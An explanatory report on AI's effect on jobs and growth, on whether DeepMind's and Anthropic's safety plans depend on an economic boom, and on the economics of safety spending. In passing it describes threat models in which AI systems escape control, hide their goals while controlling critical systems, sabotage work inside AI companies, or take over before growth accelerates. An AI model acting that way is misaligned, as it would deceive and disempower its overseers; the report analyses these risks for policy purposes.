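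### Whether the decline will spread or fade

Young workers may be only the first group affected. Firms can stop hiring more cheaply than they can dismiss people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice, which new graduates lack. If AI became better at work that now requires experience, the decline could reach older employees. So far, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds has fallen behind by only about 5 or 6 percentage points in the more exposed occupations, and education could also explain that gap.

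Firms can also cut many jobs without layoffs by hiring less. Suppose a tenth of a firm's 100 employees leave each year and it normally hires ten replacements. If it hires only five a year, it will have about 86 employees after three years, and eventually 50. Five hires a year will then be a tenth of its staff, so the hiring rate will look normal even though half the jobs are gone. Tucker found that young workers' hiring rate in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, mostly because fewer of them worked there. A recovery in that rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the problem has passed.

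A recession could speed up displacement, because firms under pressure to cut costs may automate more. In October, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could displace about 9% of US workers over a decade, up from an earlier estimate of 6–7%, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). That is about 15 million people, or 125,000 a month if spread evenly. The monthly figure is only 8% of current monthly layoffs, but displaced workers may find it harder than others to get a similar job. Goldman doesn't expect displacement to speed up before 2028, so low unemployment in 2027 would be consistent with its forecast.

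The decline could also fade. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports that the gap in job postings between the most and least exposed occupations narrowed from 40% in July to 29% in September. Two months is too short to establish a trend, but a continued recovery would suggest that part of the decline was temporary. Some Texas students are already changing what they study, which should reduce competition for entry-level jobs in exposed fields.

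Davis argues that firms cannot keep beginners out indefinitely, because they will need experienced workers in the future. That need may not lead them to hire more juniors soon, since each firm would rather recruit people another firm has trained.

AI may also help some workers change occupation. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to switch, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other employees' earnings. But people often change jobs for better pay, so AI may not have caused much of that difference.

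### What to watch

Wages could help to distinguish a fall in demand for workers from a fall in supply. If firms need fewer junior accountants, both employment and starting pay should eventually fall, whereas if fewer people want or are able to do the job, employment falls but pay rises. Wages can't be used to distinguish the effects of AI from those of high interest rates, because both reduce demand for workers. Comparing similar firms that use AI to different degrees is more useful for that.

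| What to measure | If AI is replacing workers | If other causes dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Employment of young workers in exposed occupations | The gap keeps widening and spreads to workers over 25 | The gap stabilises or closes |
| Chance that a jobseeker finds work | Falls in exposed occupations but not in others | Falls or recovers in most occupations together |
| Starting pay, and pay of people who stay in the same job | Falls behind in exposed occupations | Moves with pay elsewhere, or rises because workers are scarce |
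| Junior hiring at similar firms in the same industry | Falls more at firms that use AI heavily | Changes equally at both kinds of firm |
| Layoffs of experienced workers | Rise in exposed occupations | Stay low, or rise everywhere in a recession |

The first of these is easy to track, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* regularly updates the ADP figures by age and exposure. The comparison between firms is harder. ADP's data don't identify employers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only compare states. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most and by less in those that use it least. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but states differ in many other ways.

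The expected rise in interest rates may make next year's job figures difficult to interpret. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics told the Los Angeles Times that he expects job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, partly because of higher rates and partly because companies will use AI to do more of the work. Total employment figures cannot show how much of a slowdown is due to each.

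## Which parts of an AI safety plan depend on dramatic economic change

Most parts of AI safety plans, the published plans of developers and governments for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, depend on what AI systems can do rather than on an economic boom or mass unemployment. AI has so far raised national productivity by perhaps half a percent and has probably reduced the hiring of some young office workers, but these small effects don't mean that safety plans can wait.

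### Abilities, growth and jobs

Fast progress in AI's abilities does not necessarily bring fast GDP growth or mass job loss, though people who write or criticize safety plans often conflate the three. Better AI raises GDP a lot only if people use it widely and the tasks it cannot do don't hold back output. It causes mass job loss only if firms use it to replace workers who then fail to find other jobs. A plan to stop terrorists from using AI to make weapons does not depend on fast GDP growth or mass job loss, because the danger exists as soon as the AI is capable enough to help them.

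The British government keeps the three apart in its planning. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, describes five possible futures and scores each from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. An earlier edition treated job loss as part of adoption, but this one scores it separately so that readers don't confuse how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs.

| Scenario for 2030 | AI's abilities | Security (5 is safest) | Economic growth | Jobs |
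|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Barely affected | Losses in a few junior roles |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Modest gain | Significant layoffs in the most exposed industries |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Boom | Unemployment stable |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Weak | Unemployment as high as in a recession |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | Boom | Unemployment higher than in a recession |

AI has the same abilities in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios. In the first, most firms use it to produce more, and people stay involved in most tasks. In the second, firms replace their staff, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Consumers then spend less and much of the profit goes abroad, which cancels almost all the growth Britain could have expected.

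AI systems also have the same abilities in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but they escape control and cause service outages only in Open Frontier. The main difference is that in Open Frontier, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have nearly caught up with the best closed ones.

The growth rates in these scenarios are surprisingly low. In Take-Off, AI systems with hidden goals already control critical systems, yet growth has only returned to the pace of the post-war boom, which in Britain was about 3% a year. GO-Science thinks growth could reach unprecedented levels after that. In Augmented Growth, the economy expands by up to a third over the 2030s, or at most 2.9% a year. A safety plan triggered by growth of 15% or 30% would not take effect before 2030 in any of the five scenarios.

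The scenarios have no probabilities, and their authors chose them for contrast, so they are evidence that experts consider these combinations coherent, but not that any is likely. They also leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can test policies against them.

### The assumptions behind Google DeepMind's plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. It concentrates on misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, and misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. The AI it considers performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because this AI doesn't need to do physical work, such as fixing a roof, it could arrive without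 explosive growth, by Jones and Tonetti's estimates.

The plan rests on five assumptions:

1. Developers will keep using current methods, which combine more computing power and data with better algorithms. DeepMind therefore works on safeguards that fit these methods.
2. AI will not stop improving when it matches the most capable people. People will need help from AI to supervise it.
3. Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030. DeepMind wants safeguards that it can put in place at short notice.
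4. AI that automates research could speed up its own development. Safety researchers would then have to hand over more of their work to AI to keep up.
5. AI's abilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort. DeepMind can therefore test its safeguards on each generation and prepare for the next few.

None of these assumptions is a forecast of GDP or employment. Growth economics is mainly evidence for the fourth. Shah and colleagues cite economists on both sides, including Nordhaus, who puts growth of 20% a year at least a century away, and Erdil and Besiroglu, who consider explosive growth about as likely as not this century. Shah and colleagues also cite the estimates of returns to software research discussed earlier and a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people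 at every task.

They conclude from this only that acceleration is plausible enough to prepare for, and the evidence supports that. The plan therefore doesn't show that DeepMind expects an economic boom. Its researchers worry about having too little time to react to new abilities, and an AI company could automate its own research while the rest of the economy grew by 2% a year.

If the acceleration never happens, safety researchers will have more time, and handing their work to AI will be less urgent. The other four assumptions and most of the safeguards would still stand. The fifth assumption holds at any speed because it relates AI's abilities to the resources that go into them rather than to elapsed time.

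Economics also matters to the first assumption, though less obviously. The computing power of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Shah and colleagues cite a study that found that a run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030. It would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and they expect developers to spend that much only if earlier models suggest that the next ones will be very valuable. Disappointing economic results could discourage investors and slow AI progress. But investors can profit even if the economy hardly grows, because a company can earn a lot by replacing workers or taking customers from its rivals.

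Shah and colleagues write that their approach would "fail relatively gracefully" if progress with current methods became very slow. Much of their research would lose its relevance, but AI that never became dangerous would also need fewer safeguards. Slow economic growth alone would not have this effect. If AI kept improving while GDP grew by 2% a year, the dangers would still arrive as expected and the safeguards would be just as necessary. A switch to entirely different methods would be worse for the plan than a slowdown, because DeepMind would have to rethink its approach while AI was still advancing.

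DeepMind had not replaced the plan by mid-2026. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still call it the best place to read about their team's overall vision. The team now works more on aligning current models, partly in case the next versions of Gemini do AI research. It also worked with Epoch AI on a measure that combines many AI benchmarks, mainly to detect any acceleration in AI progress, so its early warning relies on AI abilities rather than economic statistics.

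### Safety measures at 2%, 5% and 15% growth

Anthropic has also set its triggers in terms of AI's abilities and how people use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lists four thresholds that call for stronger safeguards:

- AI could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.
- AI could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.
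- People rely on AI so much, and give it so much access, that it could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
- AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

None of the thresholds mentions GDP, employment or profit. The research threshold comes closest to an economic measure. Anthropic would consider it met if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research doubled the pace of AI progress. If developers normally achieve the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase each year. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*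 (2026), which puts much of the company's plan into practice, also uses levels of ability as triggers.

The table tests parts of both companies' plans against three rates of US growth. Growth of 2% has two columns because AI could have stalled, or it could be improving quickly but spreading slowly. The last column assumes that AI is also speeding up AI research, as Anthropic's extreme scenario would probably require. The verdicts are judgements based on what each measure is for, and neither company has published such a test.

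| Measure | 2% growth, AI stalled | 2% growth, AI improving fast | 5% growth | 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities (DeepMind) | Needed less often | Needed | Needed | Needed, but soon out of date |
| Safeguards against misuse (both) | Needed for what AI can already do | Needed | Needed | Needed, with faster updates |
| Methods for supervising AI more capable than people (DeepMind) | Mostly wasted | Needed | Needed | Needed before growth gets this fast |
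| Monitoring of AI agents and limits on their access (both) | Needed on a small scale | Needed, especially inside AI companies | Needed in many industries | Human checks too slow |
| AI that does safety research (DeepMind) | Mostly wasted | Useful, and essential if AI research accelerates | Useful, and essential if AI research accelerates | Essential |
| Security against the best-resourced attackers (Anthropic) | Probably premature | Needed | Needed | Too late to start |
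| Risk Reports every three to six months (Anthropic) | More often than necessary | Adequate | Adequate | Too slow |

Whether AI has stalled matters more for these measures than whether growth is 2% or 5%. GDP figures alone would be a poor guide to which safeguards to drop, because they look the same in both 2% columns.

At 15% growth, the main problem is speed. If AI progressed at twice its normal pace, it could change as much in the six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports as it does in a year now. Anthropic also promises an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. That helps, but a lot could still happen in 30 days.

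One part of Anthropic's policy does depend on AI's economic effects. In each Risk Report, the company has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it counts rapid growth and new medicines among those benefits, a mild economic effect weakens the case for releasing a risky model and is a reason for more caution.

### How AI could cause severe harm without a boom

The weak-links argument implies slow growth, but it also suggests that harm could come quickly. Jones points out that damage to a single link can be very harmful when everything else depends on it. He worries that someone could use AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

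In Jones and Tonetti's formula for total output, a low elasticity of substitution limits the gains from better software but increases the damage from losing it. With their elasticity of 0.3, free and unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. If an attack disabled half of all software and nothing could take its place, output would fall by 3%. If it disabled 90%, output would fall by half, or by 15% with an elasticity of 0.5. Real losses would probably be temporary, because firms keep backups and can repair their systems.

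Weak links also hinder attackers. Someone who wants to release a dangerous virus has to obtain it, grow it, keep it stable and spread it, and a failure at any step ends the attempt. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that a sudden improvement in one narrow ability is less worrying than a general one, because other abilities will still limit what AI can do.

This protection may not last. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the attacker has an 80% chance of completing each one. The whole attack then succeeds about 11% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 95%, the attack succeeds about 60% of the time. Such a change would hardly show up in GDP, but it is the kind that Anthropic's threshold for new weapons describes. The threshold concerns AI that could replace scarce experts, whose absence is now the main barrier.

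Harm also requires much less adoption than growth does. Millions of firms have to reorganise their work to raise GDP by several per cent, but a small group could carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage by AI itself to be greatest inside the major AI companies, where AI systems could influence how developers train later systems and the evidence developers use to judge safety. This could happen before most other firms had reorganised their work.

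Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects economic growth to give warning before the most powerful AI systems arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Growth would have to average about 19% a year over those four years, which would be hard to miss. He reasons that slightly weaker systems will come before the most powerful ones and will already be valuable enough to transform the economy.

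Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects roughly ordinary economic growth until the catastrophe. He thinks AI's abilities could jump suddenly, and that regulation and habit will keep weaker AI from transforming large parts of the economy before then. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, likewise argues that an AI takeover could happen before GDP accelerates, and that people could lose the ability to prevent it even earlier. He therefore objects to the common practice of defining powerful AI by a tenfold acceleration in growth.

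AI could become dangerous before it causes an economic boom, even if its abilities improve smoothly. If AI took three years to go from useful to dangerous, and firms needed ten years to reorganise around it, the danger would arrive first. Christiano's argument therefore depends on fast adoption as well as gradual progress. Even he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance at the time of the debate.

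So far, AI's abilities have improved enormously while national productivity has barely moved. This supports those who doubt that GDP is a useful warning sign. It is only weak evidence about whether a catastrophe will follow, because the same pattern would be unsurprising if AI were an ordinary technology that takes decades to spread.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the pursuit of growth is dangerous in itself, because competition, profit and speed pull developers away from safety. It proposes treating AI as a shared resource, capping the use of natural resources, and favouring AI that works as a tool over AI that acts by itself. The argument about incentives is plausible, and it applies even if the growth never arrives, because companies race for the profits they expect. The paper also claims that developers in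 a growth-oriented economy would be training AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal. This claim is much weaker, because developers train AI to complete tasks and satisfy users, which doesn't require it to value GDP.

### A plan that relies on slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have proposed a plan that rests on nearly the opposite assumption. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. They argue that new methods may appear quickly, but that turning them into useful products takes longer, and that people and institutions need longer still to change how they work. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Society would then have time to notice and correct problems.

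They therefore recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, including harm that nobody predicted. Their proposals include better incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and wide access to AI for defenders. To stop fraudulent emails, for example, they would rely more on email filters than on AI models that refuse to write them, because a model cannot determine how someone will use a persuasive email. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies because they think the restrictions would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power and would leave society exposed if they failed.

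Shah and colleagues agree with part of this. They think developers should handle most risks by releasing AI in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. They also warn that premature rules can do more harm than good, citing US airlines, where deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But they make an exception for severe harm, because people may not be able to recover from the first incident. This seems the most important objection to relying on resilience alone. A bank can refund fraud victims, but better reporting after a pandemic would not undo the harm.

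Slow adoption by hospitals and banks also does little to slow attackers or AI companies. Even ordinary firms can hand over control to AI quickly when they want more output. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI use spread. One company is weak evidence about the whole economy, but AI-assisted attacks and automated AI research would both begin with programming.

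Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that restricting access has its own weak point. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their approach to misuse assumes that dangerous abilities will appear in models from a few central developers. That assumption would not hold in GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, where open-weight models are nearly as capable as the best closed ones and users can easily remove their safeguards. DeepMind could then protect its own models perfectly and still prevent very few attacks. Society would have to rely on better defences, such as finding and repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them.

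It is less clear whether open models strengthen or weaken those defences. GO-Science assumes that attackers generally stay ahead in Open Frontier and that defenders generally keep up in Slow Burn, although AI has the same abilities in both. Its scenarios therefore can't settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right to favour openness. They suggest that resilience is worth having at any rate of growth, but that it would be too slow by itself in Take-Off, where the leading system hides its intentions and each fix seems to work.

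The two plans overlap more than their supporters' debate suggests. DeepMind's plan also includes using AI to repair flaws in critical infrastructure, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to monitor AI systems and limit what those systems can access. They disagree mainly about whether to spend money and accept restrictions now to prevent harms nobody has yet observed. Slow growth would support Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast but would not settle that disagreement.

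### Measures that do rely on a boom

Some proposals that often accompany safety plans would work only if AI made the economy, or at least a few companies, very much richer.

Income sharing is the part that most clearly depends on dramatic economic change. Suppose the US government took a quarter of the extra output AI produced and divided it equally among the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. The table shows each person's payment after five years, assuming a starting GDP of $32 trillion and normal growth of 2%.

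| Growth with AI | Extra output in the fifth year | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2.07% (Acemoglu's estimate) | $120 billion | $110 |
| 5% | $5.5 trillion | $5,100 |
| 15% | $29 trillion | $26,900 |

The payment would be more than twice a basic income of $1,000 a month at 15% growth, but at Acemoglu's rate it would not cover a week's groceries for many families. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the government could also restore knowledge workers' incomes by transferring about 9% of a much larger GDP.

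People might need help most when there is no new wealth to share. In Transformation Economy, unemployment is high, growth is weak and much of the profit belongs to foreign companies that Britain cannot easily tax. O'Neill and colleagues suggest a wealth tax and a basic income if AI replaces large numbers of workers. A government could introduce both without a boom, but it would have to tax people who had not become richer, which is politically much harder than sharing a windfall.

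The best-known trigger based on profits is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company that signs it promises to give away part of its profits if they reach a share of world output that only transformative AI could make possible. Because such profits are unlikely, the expected cost of signing today is low, which may make companies more willing to sign.

Suppose the clause took effect when a company's yearly profit reached 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion. That is several times what any company has ever earned in a year, but a company could reach it without fast economic growth. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If one company's AI did 5% of their work for the same price and the company kept half the revenue as profit, it would earn $1.25 trillion while world output stayed the same. Even in a boom, competition could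 push prices so low that no company reached the threshold. The clause therefore depends more on a few companies capturing most of the gains than on growth itself.

Profits would be a poor trigger for safety measures. A company could develop dangerous AI and use it only for its own research, or reinvest everything it earned. In Take-Off, the US government controls the most advanced systems and the public gets access only months later, so sales would come well after the systems became dangerous.

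Triggers based on GDP have a similar delay. A rule that required new safeguards once growth passed 5% would never take effect in Transformation Economy, and would probably take effect only after 2027 in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Statisticians also need time to collect and revise the figures. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of all work doubles about every nine and a half months, so it would grow by another 55% during a six-month wait for reliable data. A GDP trigger makes more sense for tax rates or public payments, which a government can correct a year later, than for protection against theft of a dangerous model.

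Safety budgets that come out of AI revenue have the same weakness as income sharing, because the money can disappear when it is still needed. A developer that spends a fixed share of its revenue on safety will spend more as it grows, so this works during a boom. But in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, a fall in the value of AI companies leads to investment cuts that hold back safety research. In Open Frontier, this happens while criminals and hostile states are using cheap, capable models that nobody can recall. If developers or governments had set money aside in a fund during good years, it would still be available after the crash.

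## Whether safety spending is justified if growth stays ordinary

Taxpayers could fund AI safety directly, even if AI has not made anyone richer. The economic case for doing so is based on how much people would pay to avoid a catastrophe, which it treats like any other risk of death.

### The price of a 1% risk

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. The figure reflects what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life.

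Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this value to the risk that AI kills everyone. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, that sum could justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

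The 5% is an upper limit because it assumes the money removes the whole risk. The table shows the same calculation with less favourable numbers.

| Risk without the spending | Share of the risk that spending removes | Worth per person | Most that is worth spending each year for twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | $100,000 | 5.9% of GDP |
| 1% | A fifth | $20,000 | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | All | $10,000 | 0.6% |
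| 0.1% | A fifth | $2,000 | 0.12% |

In the last row, the benefit to all Americans is $680 billion, or $34 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls $100 billion a year easy to justify, but a programme of that size would cost more than the benefit here. Achieving the same reduction for $10 billion a year would be worth the cost.

This calculation holds even if GDP keeps growing by 2% a year, provided AI becomes capable enough to be dangerous. It uses the value of a life today, $10 million, without any gains from AI. If AI made lives longer or richer, survival would be worth more. At $15 million a life, every figure in the last two columns would rise by half.

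### Jones's model and its results

Jones also models the best level of spending, with one possible catastrophe at the end of a ten-year period. In the main case, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of that removable part, which lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.75%.

The first three columns below describe Jones's results. The last two compare their cost and benefit, using the same $10 million and $85,000 as before.

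| Assumptions | Best spending, each year for ten years | Risk that remains | Cost per person over ten years | Value of the risk removed, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% | $134,000 | $33,000 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | $71,000 | $11,000 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | $197,000 | $80,000 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% | $50,000 | $7,000 |
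| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% | $106,000 | $43,000 |

If the risk is only 0.1%, optimal spending in the model is zero. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across these runs. It was zero in about a third of them and at least 1% of GDP in 65%.

These results are too high, since in every row the spending costs more than twice what its benefits are worth. The cause appears to be mismatched units. The model treats the decade as a single period, so spending 1% of income means spending it for ten years, but it measures the value of life in single years of consumption. It therefore makes life worth ten times too much relative to the cost.

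With consistent units, the same spending levels would be optimal for risks ten times as high. Spending 15.8% of GDP would be optimal for a 10% risk, and 8.3% for a 5% risk. For a 1% risk, the optimal amount would be zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

That zero is no more reliable than Jones's assumption about effectiveness, which is a guess. The first few billion dollars may well achieve far more per dollar than an effort the size of the whole economy. It is easier to calculate how much a given budget would have to reduce the risk to break even. For $100 billion a year over ten years, the required reduction is 0.03 percentage points, which is 3% of a 1% risk but 30% of a 0.1% risk.

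### How much risk growth would justify

Growth matters a great deal for the separate question of how much risk people should accept to get the benefits of AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024) finds that the answer depends on how quickly the gain in well-being from extra income shrinks as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility.

With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption, which puts well-being at 6 today. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.7, and a 55-fold increase raises it to 10. With a risk aversion of 2, well-being is 7 − 1/consumption, where today's consumption is 1. Doubling consumption raises well-being from 6 to 6.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

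In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction each year. With log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With the steeper utility curve, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not run the AI at all in either case.

A second model has a single risk at the start. The table applies its formula to several growth rates, assuming 2% growth without AI.

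| Growth with AI | Largest acceptable risk, log utility | Steeper curve | Steeper curve, if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.07% (Acemoglu's estimate) | 0.5% | 0.13% | 26% |
| 5% | 18% | 3.2% | 28% |
| 10% | 36% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 15% | 48% | 5.6% | 29% |
| Infinite consumption at once | Anything short of certain extinction | 7.1% | 30% |

If growth stays ordinary, a 1% risk of extinction is a bad bargain on either curve unless AI brings some other large benefit.

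Longer lives could be such a benefit. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does, and for an individual, dying of cancer is as bad as dying in an AI catastrophe. The last column hardly depends on growth, so medical progress is the best argument for taking a large risk. But AI too weak to raise growth noticeably probably wouldn't halve death rates. In the slides, Jones also raises the possibility of concentrating on narrow AI, for example for medical research, which might bring much of the benefit with less risk.

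The right curvature for the utility function is uncertain. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that the value people place on their lives rises with income more slowly than the steeper curve implies. The studies he cites suggest a risk aversion of 0.3 to 0.8, which is lower even than log utility's value of 1 and would justify larger gambles.

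In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), a revision of a 2025 paper, Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1.5, citing other estimates. At that value, they find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%, even if AI raised growth to 30% a year. With log utility, which is equivalent to a coefficient of 1, the limit is 45%.

The 0.28% limit deserves little weight. The results behind it imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is barely worth living, so people already have nearly all the well-being that consumption can bring. A year of life would then be worth more than 400 years of consumption. With Jones's value of six years, the same calculation gives a limit of about 16%.

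Growiec and Prettner also estimate what society would pay to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With log utility, it would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, if safe AI would bring 30% growth, and 71% if safe AI would bring only 5% growth. Most of the willingness to pay comes from wanting to survive, whatever the growth rate.

### Counting only people alive today

Some advocates of safety spending rely on longtermism, the view that protecting the enormous number of people who could live in the future is a moral priority. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think governments should not use this argument, because many voters reject it and it could justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction.

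They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation for the United States is:

- A 0.1-point reduction saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
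- At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. The package would therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if benefits to future generations were ignored, and this result doesn't depend on an economic boom.

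The case for the package gives weaker support to AI safety in particular, because AI accounts for at most $10 billion of it and most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. But by the same method, $10 billion for AI would need to lower the chance of catastrophe by only about one in 65,000 to cover its cost.

### Guesses about the risk

Every result so far depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Jones chose 1% as a conservative figure. In the survey he cites, of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari warns that such answers are sensitive to framing, and quotes critics who think the survey took the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Growiec and Prettner list a much lower figure of 0.38% from superforecasters, which would still make complete safety worth $38,000 a person.

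Growiec and Prettner calculate the risk from four chances: that AI able to do all human work arrives, that it takes over important decisions, that its goals conflict with human welfare, and that, if they don't at first, they do later and nobody can correct them. If each chance is 50%, the total risk is 19%. They acknowledge that no expert has estimated the four chances separately and that their own numbers are rough guesses.

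One of their strongest claims is that society would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even at AI researcher Yann LeCun's risk estimate of below 0.01%. But their calculation assumes that AI has already taken over, which raises the risk to about 2%, or 200 times as high. Including the chance that AI never takes over lowers one of their typical results from 25% of consumption to about 0.14%.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. Considering those incentives could lower the estimate of the risk. But Lashkari notes that people may dislike unknown odds more than known ones, and someone who plans for the worst plausible probability would usually spend more on safety.

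### What the money would buy

The return on safety research is even less certain than the risk. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* points out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing that risk. If some safety research also makes AI more capable, a larger budget could increase the danger. This is a serious objection to quickly spending 5% of GDP on safety, but a weaker one to funding work that is unlikely to backfire, such as testing models or securing them against theft.

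Lashkari also doubts that one can separate spending on safety from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. He compares AI with climate change, where the dangers are more concrete and the trends easier to predict. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, so spending several per cent of GDP on AI safety would be extraordinary by that standard.

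Current spending is far below any of these amounts. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Spending has surely grown since, but the practical choice is still whether to spend the next few billion dollars, which a very small reduction in risk would justify.

### Who would pay

In Jones's model, a single representative person pays for safety and receives the benefit. Chevalier observes in a published comment, *Existential AI risk* (2025), that real countries would have to divide the cost. A country that pays for safety research protects everyone, so others have a reason to let it pay. If it restricts its own AI companies instead, other countries may speed up theirs. Shulman and Thornley see the same problem as a reason to cooperate, because a $1 trillion programme that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points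 would cost the United States more than it gained but could be worthwhile for a group of countries.

Chevalier uses asteroid defence to estimate how much governments actually spend to prevent extinction. The United States has spent about $3 billion, by a generous estimate, and she guesses that this halved the risk of a devastating impact. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes from Jones. At the lower value, avoiding a 1% risk from AI would justify spending at most 0.44% of GDP a year over twenty years.

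Low spending doesn't show that people place little value on survival. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority. Voters may find it hard to judge whether spending matches a very small risk, and harder still with AI, because experts disagree about the odds. Her comparison is therefore better for predicting what governments will do than for deciding how much they should spend.

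The cost could also fall on AI companies and their customers. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two ways for a company to give safety research more computing power. The company can divert it from customers, who lose some services now, or from research on more capable AI, which delays better models for everyone.

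Gan finds that taking computing power for safety research from customers does less harm than taking it from capabilities research, if customers can use most of the computing power freed when capabilities research ends. If they can't, delaying capabilities research does them little harm, and it should give up some computing power too. In his main scenario, customers give up services worth about two months of normal use, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. These figures are not forecasts, because both the starting risks and the productivity of safety research are assumptions.

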